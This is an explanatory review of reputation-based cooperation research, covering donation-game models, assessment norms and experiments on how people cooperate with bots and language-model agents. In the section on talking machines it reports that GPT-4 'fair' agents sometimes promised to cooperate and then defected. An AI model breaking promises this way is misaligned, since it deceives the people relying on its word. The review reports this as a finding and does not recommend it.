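# Reputation and indirect reciprocity in populations of people and machines

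## How reputation keeps strangers cooperating

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. A helps B, and a third party, C, later helps A because of it. Direct reciprocity (I help you, you help me) explains why neighbours and regular trading partners treat each other well, but not why people help strangers they will never meet again. Indirect reciprocity is one of the main explanations for that. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term, and in the 1980s he argued that moral systems arise from it.

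Until recently, every party to such an exchange was a person. Now machines also ask for help, give it, watch what others do and report on it. Researchers have begun to study whether reputation still works in mixed populations, where people and machines can help or refuse each other. The word "machine" covers scripted bots that follow a few fixed instructions, robots, and agents built on large language models (the systems behind chatbots). A result for one kind may not hold for the others. Nearly all of this research takes its games and vocabulary from earlier work on people alone.

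### The donation game

Researchers usually study cooperation between strangers with the donation game. One player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither player's payoff changes. Game theorists call helping "cooperating" and refusing "defecting".

Suppose the benefit of help is 2 and the cost is 1. If Anna helps Ben, she loses 1 and he gains 2. If she refuses, nothing changes for either of them. If Anna considers only her own payoff, she will refuse, whoever Ben is. But if everybody reasons this way, everybody ends up with 0, whereas they would each end up with 1 if everybody gave help once and received it once.

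Now suppose that Carla can help Anna tomorrow, and that Carla helps only people who helped when they last had the chance. If Anna helps Ben, she loses 1 today and gains 2 tomorrow, for a net gain of 1. If she refuses, she gets 0 on both days. Helping now leaves Anna better off, even though Ben never returns the help, because Carla knows what Anna did and acts on it.

Carla is a discriminator, meaning she helps those in good standing and refuses to help those in bad standing. In most models, this strategy competes with two simpler ones, always helping and never helping, which both ignore reputation.

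### How much strangers need to know

Carla will not always know what Anna did. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out how often she has to. Call q the probability that a player knows the other's reputation, and let discriminators give strangers the benefit of the doubt when they know nothing. Somebody who refused last time then still gets help with probability 1 − q. What the refusal costs is the help that informed donors withhold, which is worth q × b on average. Helping saves that loss and costs c, so it can pay only if

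q > c/b.

If help is worth b = 2 to the receiver and takes c = 1 from the giver, players must know each other's reputations more than half the time for helping to be worthwhile. When they know them with probability q = 0.75, a player who refuses to help saves 1 but loses 1.5 in expected help, so helping is better. At q = 0.4, the player loses only 0.8, so refusing is better. The threshold for q is c/b, so if b is ten times c, players need to know each other's reputations in only one encounter in ten. Nowak and Sigmund compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping relatives is advantageous if the degree of relatedness, rather than q, exceeds c/b.

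The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a good reputation benefits only a player who has more rounds to play. In this model each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in any round, and only the last act as donor counts towards reputation. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 5 when q = 0.75. A player who expects five rounds will be a recipient about two-thirds of a time, on average, before next acting as donor. Multiplying this by bq, which is 1.5 here, gives 1, the cost of helping, so the player breaks even at five rounds.

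There must also be enough discriminators. If only a fraction x of the players check reputations, a player who refuses to help loses q × x × b. In a long game with the same numbers, x must be above two-thirds, or the players who never help take over. Discriminators can therefore persist in a population where they are already dominant, but a few of them cannot take over a population. Adding programmed discriminators from outside could change this.

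Nowak and Sigmund also ran simulations with a finer measure of reputation, an image score that rises by one point each time a player helps and falls by one each time the player refuses. Each of 100 players had a personal threshold and helped anyone whose score was at least that high. Players who earned more left more offspring with the same threshold. The population started with a random mix of thresholds, but by generation 166 every player helped anyone whose score was not negative.

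When offspring in the model occasionally took up a random strategy, cooperation did not last. Discriminators drove out defectors, but when everyone has a good score, people who help unconditionally do just as well as discriminators, and their numbers can grow by chance. Once unconditional helpers are common, defectors can exploit them and return, so indiscriminate helping harms cooperation in the long run.

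Cooperation was also less common in larger groups, where the same number of onlookers was a smaller share of the population. When about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up on average 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

### Four ways to judge an act

An image score records what a donor did and ignores whom she did it to. Many people would object that turning away a known cheat is different from turning away a decent person. An assessment rule is the rule by which observers turn an act, and sometimes also the recipient's standing, into a good or bad reputation for the donor; the literature often calls it a social norm. Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, a modelling study of mixed populations, compare four common ones:

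| Rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

The rules differ only over recipients in bad standing. Suppose Ben is in bad standing and Anna refuses to help him. She loses her good name among observers who use image scoring or shunning, but keeps it among those who use simple standing or stern judging. If she helps him, she keeps her good name under image scoring and simple standing but loses it under shunning and stern judging. Simple standing is the most lenient rule, because Anna can lose her good name only by refusing someone in good standing. Under stern judging she has a duty to refuse Ben, and under shunning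 she loses her good name whether she helps him or not.

Refusing to help someone because of their bad reputation is called justified defection. Under image scoring, observers lower the refuser's reputation anyway, which *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls the rule's "Achilles heel". Discriminators make defection unprofitable by refusing to help defectors, but each refusal damages their own reputations. If they helped defectors instead, they would keep their good reputations but remove the incentive to cooperate.

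Mistakes make this worse. Suppose Anna means to help but fails, perhaps because she misread the request, and gets a bad reputation. Ben, a discriminator, refuses to help her, and under image scoring he gets a bad reputation too. Carla then refuses Ben, and the refusals keep spreading from one mistake, even though everyone means well. Under simple standing, Ben keeps his good reputation because his refusal was justified, and Anna recovers hers the next time she helps anyone. Panchanathan and Boyd's *A tale of two defectors* showed theoretically that once errors occur, image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity, but a standing rule can. Shunning also failed to sustain cooperation in the simulations that Pires and Santos ran without machines, even when they raised the benefit to 8.

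Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that remain stable despite errors and found eight, called the "leading eight". These include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) gives a complete description of the stable rules, allowing for several kinds of error. Both results assume that everyone agrees about who is good.

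### When observers disagree

Theorists call a reputation public when everyone holds the same view of each player. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes this assumption as a central authority issuing a verdict that the whole population adopts. A website that shows one rating to all visitors comes fairly close. In ordinary social life, reputations are more often private, meaning that each observer keeps their own view. These views can differ because people see different events and sometimes misread the same one.

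A disagreement about one person can spread to others. Suppose Dan saw Anna refuse to help somebody and thinks she is bad, while Carla missed it and thinks she is good. Both now watch Ben meet Anna, and both use stern judging. If Ben refuses to help her, Dan approves and Carla disapproves. If he helps her, their judgments are reversed. Either way, they will disagree about Ben too, and then about whoever deals with him.

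Under simple standing, the observers' disagreement about Anna leads them to disagree about Ben only if he refuses to help her, because both approve of helping anyone. Image scoring is a cruder rule, but it has the advantage that the disagreement never spreads to Ben, because neither observer considers Anna's standing when judging him.

*We both think you did wrong* (2023) reports that, in theory, a single disagreement can spread through a population, without any further error, until all opinions are bad or practically random. Strict rules suffer most. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) reports that stern judging fails once people disagree, and that a similar rule called Judging splits a population into many hostile camps and produces the least cooperation of the leading eight.

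It is less clear how well the lenient rules do. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) cites a mathematical result that simple standing can remain stable when players form private opinions of each other and make errors, but stern judging cannot. It also cites simulations in which strategies arise and spread partly by chance. In these, none of the leading eight norms could maintain cooperation against players who always help and players who never do. Both results can hold because a norm that resists a rare invader may still be lost over a long series of chance events.

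One possible repair is to keep graded scores instead of rating people only as good or bad, so that a single misjudged act does not flip a reputation. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* makes the case for this. Another is for people to talk to each other, which can bring their opinions back into line if what they say is accurate.

### What people actually do

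Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested whether real people reward givers. They had Swiss students play in eight groups of ten. A donor could give up 2 francs so that the recipient got 4, the same ratio as in the example of Anna and Ben. The students played under pseudonyms and knew that the person they helped would have no chance to repay them. Each student was a donor six times and a recipient six times, and donors could see every previous time the recipient had given or refused. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing.

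This fits image scoring, but it fits simple standing about as well, since people who give a lot look good under both. To separate the two, Manfred Milinski and colleagues planted a player in each group with secret instructions always to refuse to give. Milinski (2016) explains in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* that any discriminator should turn such a player away. If participants accept justified defection, those who refuse the planted player should suffer no loss. The others punished them almost as often as image scoring predicts and much more often than standing predicts. Participants also seemed to expect this, since after refusing the planted player they refused everyone else less often.

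So people appeared to use the rule that theorists had rejected. Milinski suggests they did so because a simple tally of yes and no is more reliable when information is missing. To decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know the recipient's standing, which depends on whether the recipient's own last refusal was justified, and so on. One missing piece of information can leave the question open. With a tally, someone with a score of +15 is clearly generous even if a few of their decisions went unseen.

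Later evidence is more mixed. *Helping in humans and other animals*, a review, notes that newer experiments do find people taking the context of an act into account. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, 200 participants recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing service rated donors who helped or refused good and bad recipients. They judged refusing a bad recipient to be neither justified nor unjustified. This evidence suggests that human judgement falls somewhere between the rules in the table, so a model that assumes people follow any one of them exactly is a simplification.

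People also act as if they know that a reputation is valuable. In another experiment that Milinski reviews, groups of six alternated between paying into a common pot and playing a helping game. Each participant had two pseudonyms, one used in both activities and one used only for the pot. Participants contributed much more under the name used in both, because that record would follow them into the helping game, and many kept their money when using the other name.

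All of these participants saw the records for themselves. The classic test of hearsay, Sommerfeld (2008) in *Behaviour from an Evolutionary Point of View*, put 126 students in 14 groups of nine. A donor could pay €1.25 to give the recipient €2. At times, students looked at another player's past decisions and wrote a short comment, which might later be the only information a third student had about that player. The comments were honest, although the students had nothing to lose by lying, and players who had given more often received kinder ones. Readers helped more when the comment was favourable. However, students who relied on gossip helped the most generous players less, and the stingiest players more, than students who had seen the decisions directly.

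More worryingly, comments swayed students even when they could also see the record. The experimenter had taken these comments from preliminary sessions ("a really cool guy", "nasty miser"), but the students believed that they described the decisions on the screen, so the comments should have told them nothing new. With the record alone, 62% helped. With a favourable comment added, 75% did, and with an unfavourable one, 50%. About 44% of the students changed their decision between the versions with and without a comment, most of them in the direction of the gossip.

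In other rounds, students read a real comment about the recipient and a remark on its writer's character. Calling the writer generous or uncooperative made no significant difference to how many students helped. Sommerfeld suggests two explanations: the extra information is too much to keep in mind, and people do not expect generous players to gossip more honestly. In a follow-up with eleven groups of twelve, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008) found in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* that having several comments about a player helped steer money towards cooperators. They argue that a false comment has little effect as long as it is in the minority.

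Nearly all of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums under pseudonyms. *Helping in humans and other animals* stresses that evidence from outside the laboratory is thin. One exception is *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, by van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016). On a website where members offer each other free services, they created new profiles that differed only in their history of serving others, then sent out many requests. Requests from profiles with a history of giving were more likely to be granted.

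### Where a machine can stand

A machine can take any role in these games, but each role raises a difficulty. When a machine is the recipient, the donor is giving money to something that may have no use for it, whatever its record. It may also be unclear whether refusing a machine should hurt a person's reputation. When a machine is the donor, it can build a record, but observers may give it less credit than they would give a person for the same act, or attribute its generosity to whoever programmed it.

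A machine acting as an observer could watch far more encounters than any human bystander and give everyone the same verdict. That would make private reputation more like public reputation, on which the more hopeful theory depends, but it would also spread every one of the machine's mistakes to the whole population at once. Finally, a machine could act as a gossip. In Sommerfeld's experiment, a stranger's remark swayed students even when the actual record was on the screen in front of them, and a language model can write thousands of such remarks.

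## Direct cooperation with partners known to be machines

People often cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine, a drop researchers call the machine penalty. It appears even in two-player games with no audience, where neither player can gain or lose a reputation. People may therefore cooperate less with a machine that has a good record than with a person who has the same record.

Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, which amounts to two donation games at once. Each player decides whether to help the other without knowing what the other will do. If helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the other player 2, two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who defect earn nothing. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. In a single game, a player always earns more by defecting. When the same pair plays many rounds, each player can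 respond to the other's last move, and this direct reciprocity can make cooperation worthwhile.

### Less generosity, similar strategy

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. They reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt one-to-one with either a machine or a person. The machines included chatbots, robots and virtual characters, and hidden humans operated some of them. Both kinds of partner had to play the same role and perform equally well, so that differences in skill would not drive the results. The pooled analysis uses 468 effect sizes from 146 of the studies. Four of its 23 categories matter most here:

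| Response to the partner | Difference with a machine (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |

Hedges' g is the gap between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a value of −0.65 means the average person with a machine partner is less generous than about three-quarters of people with a human partner.

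Prosocial behaviour means voluntary acts that benefit the partner, such as sharing money in a dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Moral engagement includes moral acts and intentions, and guilt about treating the partner badly. Behavioural trust means taking a risk that succeeds only if the partner acts as hoped. Strategic economic behaviour covers choices in games where each player's earnings depend on what both do.

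People rely on a machine and play games against it much as they would with a person, but give it less than they would give a person when they have nothing to gain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people grant machines the same instrumental value as humans but less intrinsic value.

Helping in the donation game can benefit the recipient and also improve the donor's own reputation. If people help mainly out of concern for the recipient, they should help machines less than they help people, but if they help mainly to look good, they might help both equally, provided that observers give credit for helping a machine. The meta-analysis cannot settle this because it covers only interactions between two partners.

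The two clear gaps are based on only nine and eight studies, though those studies agree closely. For strategic behaviour, the confidence interval only just includes zero, so a small penalty is possible. Most of the experiments involved a single meeting. No study of generative AI met the inclusion criteria, so the averages describe how people responded to an older generation of machines.

### The label and the conduct

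A choice in the prisoner's dilemma can reflect both calculation and concern for the partner. In several experiments with this game, people cooperated clearly less with partners they knew to be machines. They may object to playing with a machine at all, or to the way it plays.

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of a partner's actual identity from the effect of what participants believed it to be, by misinforming some of them. The 698 participants, recruited online, each played at least 50 rounds with one partner. About half had a human partner and half had a bot, and in each group the experimenters told roughly half the participants the truth and the rest the opposite. The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses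 and punishes prolonged defection, but it did not chat.

Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game while the bots kept their partners cooperating. Participants who thought they were playing a bot cooperated less throughout, whether or not they were right. A bot that passed as human drew more cooperation than an actual human did, but disclosing that it was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points and eliminated this advantage.

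The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did by the second, even between participants whose partners had made the same opening move. This suggests that people gave a supposed bot less credit for the same behaviour. Fifty rounds of experience did not remove the gap. The experimenters told another 190 participants that people do better when they treat the bot like a human, but these participants behaved much like those who were not told this.

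The label also affected the bot's algorithm, S++, which estimates the payoff it can expect and becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation as that estimate falls. The estimate fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot, because they defected more. People's prejudice can therefore worsen the conduct of a machine that learns from them, and a later observer would see that conduct but not its cause.

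In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported experiments in which participants in the United States expected an AI player to be as cooperative as a human one, yet cooperated with it less. The researchers called this algorithm exploitation. The result is evidence against the idea that people cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to defect.

One of the games shows how exploitation differs from distrust. The first player can end the game, leaving both with 30 points, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. Her partner has already cooperated by then, so if she takes the 100 points, she is exploiting that cooperation rather than protecting herself from defection.

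Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the games with 600 participants in Japan and compared them with the 604 in the original American study. Everyone played a single round, and the instructions described the AI as a system being developed to reason similarly to humans. The Japanese participants, unlike the Americans, cooperated with the AI as much as with people. Americans felt bad about exploiting a cooperative human but not a cooperative machine, while the Japanese felt much the same in both cases. The researchers had expected to find algorithm exploitation in Japan too, though possibly less of it.

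The comparison shows that the penalty is not universal, though two countries are too few to show which cultural difference matters. It also supports the distinction in the meta-analysis, since the American participants felt free to take advantage of the machine more than they distrusted it. In their review of the field, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) similarly conclude from this line of research that people can respond to a machine's actions without feeling obliged to return its cooperation.

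### Machines that can talk

Unlike language models, the machines in those experiments could not hold a conversation. Talking is one of the most reliable ways to raise cooperation between people.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The students knew that their partner changed every round. Before choosing, each player sent the other two messages. Some students played with each other, and the rest played with agents built on GPT-4, then one of the most advanced language models. The agents were instructed to adopt one of three characters. Cooperative agents aimed to help their partner, selfish agents considered only their own score, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one, with slightly more weight on their own. None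 of the agents had instructions about when to cooperate or whether to keep a promise.

When students knew that they were playing machines, they cooperated about as much with fair agents as with people, but less with cooperative or selfish agents. The gap was 0.11 standard deviations for fair agents, which was not significant, 0.52 for cooperative agents and 0.97 for selfish agents. The main results were the same in a second version, where the experimenters told students only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans".

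The cooperative agents' poor results are more surprising than the selfish agents'. The cooperative agents cooperated almost every time and kept their promises, and students rated them as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners, but students still exploited them. The experimenters offered a bonus for guessing how often other students cooperated. With cooperative agents, guesses split between students who expected others to cooperate in return and students who expected them to take advantage. With fair agents, students expected more cooperation from each other than even in the games between people. These expectations were the strongest predictor of how much a student cooperated.

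Fair agents sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected, mostly because they judged cooperation too risky or too unequal. Wang and colleagues suggest that this made them seem more human, because people also cooperate on the condition that others do. Human cooperation was highest when agents broke a few promises and lowest when they broke many. But this correlation rests on only three characters, which also differed in what they wrote and how often they defected, so it does not show that breaking promises helps. A simpler explanation is that students learned over ten rounds that they could not count on these machines to cooperate whatever the students did. Students could not look up an individual agent's record, but they had seen how the machines played as a group.

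These students could not expect their partner to reward or punish them later. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, instead studied games in which the same two players meet repeatedly. Their 234 participants, at two British universities, each played seven games of the prisoner's dilemma, and every game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Most participants knowingly played with GPT-5.2, a more recent language model, and each new game used a fresh copy with no memory of earlier games.

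Both players earned 30 points a round if they cooperated and 17 if they defected. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 37 and left the other with nothing. Defecting therefore gains 7 points at first, but if the partner then defects for the rest of the game, it costs 13 points in every later round. With an 80% chance of continuing, a player can expect four more rounds, so the expected loss is 52. More generally, if δ is the chance of another round, the threat of permanent retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile when

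δ ≥ (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35.

At 0.8, even a purely selfish player should cooperate with a partner who will retaliate against defection. But if each player expects the other to defect, defecting is the best reply, so their choices depend heavily on what they expect of each other.

Without chat, participants cooperated with the chatbot in 49% of rounds. One conversation before each game raised this to 84%, and a conversation before every round raised it to 85%. Participants who talked to another person before every round cooperated 76% of the time, so these results don't suggest that people cooperate less with machines than with people once they can talk. The difference between the chatbot and a human partner was borderline significant over all seven games, and it shrank to three percentage points in the last three.

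The comparison with human partners is imperfect because the games between people took place at a different university from the chatbot games with chat before every round. People also had 40 seconds to talk to each other but 120 seconds to talk to the chatbot, which needed time to reply.

The chatbot behaved much the same whether or not it could chat. It nearly always cooperated in the first round, rarely defected first and retaliated when its partner defected. In the games without chat, only 50–65% of participants cooperated in the first round. Cooperation broke down in 64% of those games, and in nearly all of them the human defected first. Anwar and Georgalos see this as consistent with people exploiting a benevolent machine. But they did not have people play each other without chat, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of this was due to the partner being a machine.

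They also estimated which strategies best fitted each participant's choices. Among those who talked before every round, about 40% of participants with a human partner seemed to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Nobody seemed to play it with the chatbot, and the most common strategy there was unconditional cooperation, at about 40%. The two strategies look identical until somebody defects, and only about one in six rounds in the chatbot games came after a defection. The estimates are therefore a better guide to what people did while both sides cooperated than to what they would do if the chatbot defected. They are only weak evidence that people hold each other to account but are content to go along with a machine.

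The two experiments provide different kinds of evidence against the penalty. In the repeated game, selfish players had good reason to cooperate with a chatbot that retaliates, so their cooperation need not reflect concern for it. This fits the finding that people's strategic behaviour is similar with machines and humans. The students in China had no such reason, because they never expected to meet the same partner again. Their cooperation with fair agents is therefore stronger evidence that people can extend ordinary social preferences to a machine, although it depended on the machine being fair.

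### Groups in which nobody can see who gave

In larger groups, a machine's label may matter less because its behaviour is harder to pick out. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested this with 236 participants in groups of three people and one simple scripted bot. They played a public goods game in which each member received 100 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members. Each token contributed returned only 0.375 tokens to its giver, so members earned more individually by giving nothing, even though the group earned the most when everyone gave everything.

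The groups played ten rounds. Some participants read that the fourth member was a person, and others that it was an AI. The bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round.

The researchers had predicted lower contributions with an AI in the group, but found no sign of them. Average contributions under the two labels differed by 0.4 tokens. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than five tokens in either direction, though the researchers chose that margin after registering their plans. Nearly a fifth of participants doubted what they had read about their group, but excluding them did not change the result.

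Participants gave more when the rest of the group had given more in the previous round, and they tended to stick to their own earlier level. In this sense they responded to the group's conduct rather than to the label. But whether the bot itself gave everything or nothing made no significant difference, probably because its contribution was hard to detect in a total that also included two other people's.

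Players could not acquire individual reputations, because after each round participants saw only the group's total and their own earnings. The chance q of knowing another player's reputation is therefore zero, so Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q > c/b, cannot hold. Even a discriminator who knew that the bot had given nothing could not have withheld tokens from it without also withholding them from the two other people, because the pot pays all four members equally.

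The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat a machine with its own record. It may also depend on people being in the majority. Mutzner and colleagues contrast it with experiments by Kinga Makovi and colleagues, in which a penalty did appear among people who believed all their partners were machines. Only a combination of rewards and punishments removed that penalty.

### Carrying habits over to people

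Playing with machines may also change how people treat each other afterwards. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two experiments with 4,171 American adults in total. Participants first played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner whom the experimenters described as either a bot or a person. This partner was always a script that cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. Participants then played ten rounds with a new partner, who was another participant.

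As in the earlier research, people cooperated less with a partner they thought was a bot, and they continued to cooperate less in the second game, when their new partner was human. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating with the new partner were 0.48 times those of participants who thought they had previously played a person. In the second experiment, their odds were 0.74 times as high. If 60% would otherwise have cooperated, these odds ratios would lower the figure to about 42% and 53%.

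The first partner's behavior also affected how much people cooperated in the new game. In the first experiment, the odds of cooperating were 3.11 times as high after a tit-for-tat partner as after one who played randomly. In the second, they were 1.93 times as high. Partners who always cooperated had a smaller positive effect, and partners who always defected made people less cooperative after the first few rounds of the new game. These effects were about the same size whether participants had believed their first partner was a bot or a person.

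Playing tit-for-tat can therefore more than offset the effect of a bot's label, at least for a while. Multiplying the two ratios from the second experiment (1.93 × 0.74) gives about 1.4, so participants who had just played a tit-for-tat bot were more cooperative than those who had played a random partner labelled as a person. But in that experiment the benefit of tit-for-tat had faded by the fifth round.

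The larger effect of the label in the first experiment may be inflated. Participants who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their second partner was a bot too. The experimenters had also paired people who had met the same kind of first partner, so two people who had just played a bot that always defected could easily mistake each other for bots. In the second experiment they paired people at random, and the general difference in suspicion disappeared. The effect of the label was smaller but still there, which makes 0.74 the more reliable figure.

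Harrell and Traeger think empathy partly explains why participants who expected to play a bot cooperated less with a human partner later. In the second experiment, they asked participants how much compassion they felt for their first partner and how hard they were trying to see things from that partner's point of view. Participants who expected a bot scored lower, and those with lower scores cooperated less with the later human partner. Adjusting for these scores moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, so empathy explains at most part of the effect. The experimenters measured empathy but did not manipulate it, so something else that varies with it could be responsible.

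Carry-over resembles indirect reciprocity in that what happens between A and B changes how A and C treat each other, but it does not involve reputation. The new partner knew nothing about the first game, and participants passed on the treatment they had received to somebody who had not earned it. Both processes could occur at once in a mixed population. People might become less helpful to each other after dealing with machines even if everyone's reputation was accurate.

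Harrell and Traeger followed participants only through the ten rounds after the first game, so how long such effects last is unknown. Yasseri and colleagues describe another case of carry-over. In an experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and colleagues, pairs of people drove robotic vehicles remotely and had to give way to each other. Automatic steering made the drivers less likely to return each other's concessions, even after the experimenters switched the steering off. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish a habit that outlasts one encounter from a new social norm, which would also need shared expectations and reinforcement from other people. To show that machines are changing norms, researchers would have to follow the same people through many encounters with machines and with each other.

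## Whether a machine with a good record gets help

None of the machines in those experiments had a record a new partner could look up. A machine can build one by helping others, but it gains from the record only if people then treat it better. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) tested whether they do in two online experiments with 4,177 adults in the United States. The machines were scripted bots, and participants saw each one only as a picture of a robot with a letter for a name. Every token a player gave away doubled in value for the recipient, so the benefit of help was twice its cost, as in the example of Anna and Ben.

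Participants gave more to bots that had helped others than to bots that had not. But a good record earned a bot less than it earned a person, and people who helped bots got slightly less credit than people who helped people.

### A ring of four players

In their first experiment, Harrell and Traeger placed 2,192 participants in rings of four players, here called Anna, Ben, Carla and Dan. Anna gives Ben between 0 and 10 tokens. Dan sees how much she gave and then gives to her. Carla then does the same for Dan, and Ben for Carla. Anna sees what Ben gave, and the next round begins. Nobody gives to the player they receive from, so help can come back only through a third party. Players never learned how much they had received, so they could not pass on good or bad treatment.

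Each ring contained two participants and two bots in random positions. A bot gave as many tokens as it had seen its recipient give, or all 10 if it moved first. Harrell and Traeger chose this rule because earlier work, including the model by Pires and Santos, suggests that agents who reward generosity and punish selfishness encourage people to give, while agents who always help or never help discourage it. They told about half the participants which players were bots and told the rest that all four players were people. Since the bots followed the same rule in both conditions, the comparison isolates the effect of being told which players were bots.

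Over eleven rounds, participants who knew about the bots gave 0.54 fewer tokens per turn to recipients with the same record (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.73). In an experiment on human partners with the same stakes, Melamed, Simpson and Abernathy (2020, *The Robustness of Reciprocity*) found that donors gave 0.41 more tokens out of 10 when one onlooker could later reward them. Knowing about the bots therefore reduced giving by slightly more than the onlooker increased it.

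Participants still gave more to recipients with better records, adding 0.38 tokens for each extra token the recipient had given. This effect was about as strong among participants who knew about the bots. On the fitted line, a recipient who had given nothing received about 5 tokens, and one who had given all 10 received between 8 and 9.

Nearly all of the loss came from participants whose recipient in the ring was a known bot. They gave 0.73 tokens less than they would have given a person. Participants who gave to a person but knew there were bots elsewhere in the ring gave about as much as those who thought everyone was human, though this estimate is imprecise. Whether a participant's own reward would come from a known bot or a person also made no significant difference.

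These numbers are consistent with each other. Two of a participant's three fellow players were bots, so about two-thirds of participants had to give to one, and two-thirds of 0.73 is 0.49, close to the overall loss. If each token on the record brings in 0.38, a bot must give roughly two tokens more than a person to offset the label and receive the same amount.

The loss also spreads to other players. Suppose Ben is a bot, and Anna gives him one token less than she would give a person. Dan sees that Anna gave less, so he gives her one token less if he is also a bot, or about 0.4 less if he is a person. Carla then sees that Dan gave less, and so on around the ring. The figure of 0.54 leaves out these later losses because it compares recipients who had given the same amount, so the total fall in giving was probably larger.

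### Whether a bot deserves help

Participants might have given less because they stopped caring about their reputation when playing with bots, or because they thought a bot was not worth helping. To test these explanations, Harrell and Traeger paused the game in rounds 4 and 8, after participants had seen what their recipient had given but before they decided what to give. They asked participants how much they cared about the opinion of the player who would give to them, and whether their recipient deserved help.

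Concern for reputation barely differed between the two conditions, even among participants whose reward depended on a known bot. But in *Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams*, a dictator game study with 128 participants, Chen, Hu and Zhai (2023) found that moral constraints affected people's concern for their reputation differently depending on whether their partner was a robot or a person. The ring experiment is better evidence on indirect reciprocity because it had many more participants and another player could act on the reputation each participant earned.

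Participants thought that known bots deserved less help than people with the same record, and they gave 0.70 tokens more for each extra point of deservingness. Harrell and Traeger conclude that the bots received less because the norm that a generous player has earned help is weaker when the player is a machine.

Their estimates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Participants rated known bots about 0.24 points lower, which at 0.70 tokens per point accounts for about 0.17 tokens of the loss. After Harrell and Traeger adjusted for the ratings, a loss of 0.38 tokens remained. It was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07), but it is more than twice the part that the ratings explain. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because participants rated the bot just before giving tokens, and someone who already meant to give little could have called it undeserving to justify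 that.

### Giving in front of an audience

Each gift in the ring rewarded the recipient for past generosity and also built the giver's own reputation. Harrell and Traeger's second experiment separated these effects. Another 1,985 participants each made 16 choices about whether to keep a single token or give it away. They met new partners every time, and the experimenters always told them truthfully whether each partner was a person or a bot.

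The first four choices were private. In another four, a third player would learn what the participant had done and then decide whether to give the participant a token. In the remaining eight, the participant was the third player. They saw whether one player had helped or refused another, and then chose whether to help the first. The choices covered every combination of people and bots.

Participants were more generous to both people and bots when a third player was watching. Harrell and Traeger's statistical model implies that a participant of average generosity would give to a person 57% of the time in private and 81% of the time when watched. The same participant would give to a bot 15% of the time in private and 47% when watched.

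The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues could not show whether people would help a machine in order to look good. In this study, being seen more than tripled giving to bots, so evidently many people would. Bots still received less in public than people did in private. Participants always made the private choices first, so some of the increase may reflect practice with the task.

It made no difference whether the player watching was a person or a bot. Participants acted as if a bot would reward them for generosity about as reliably as a person would, although nobody had told them how the bots would choose.

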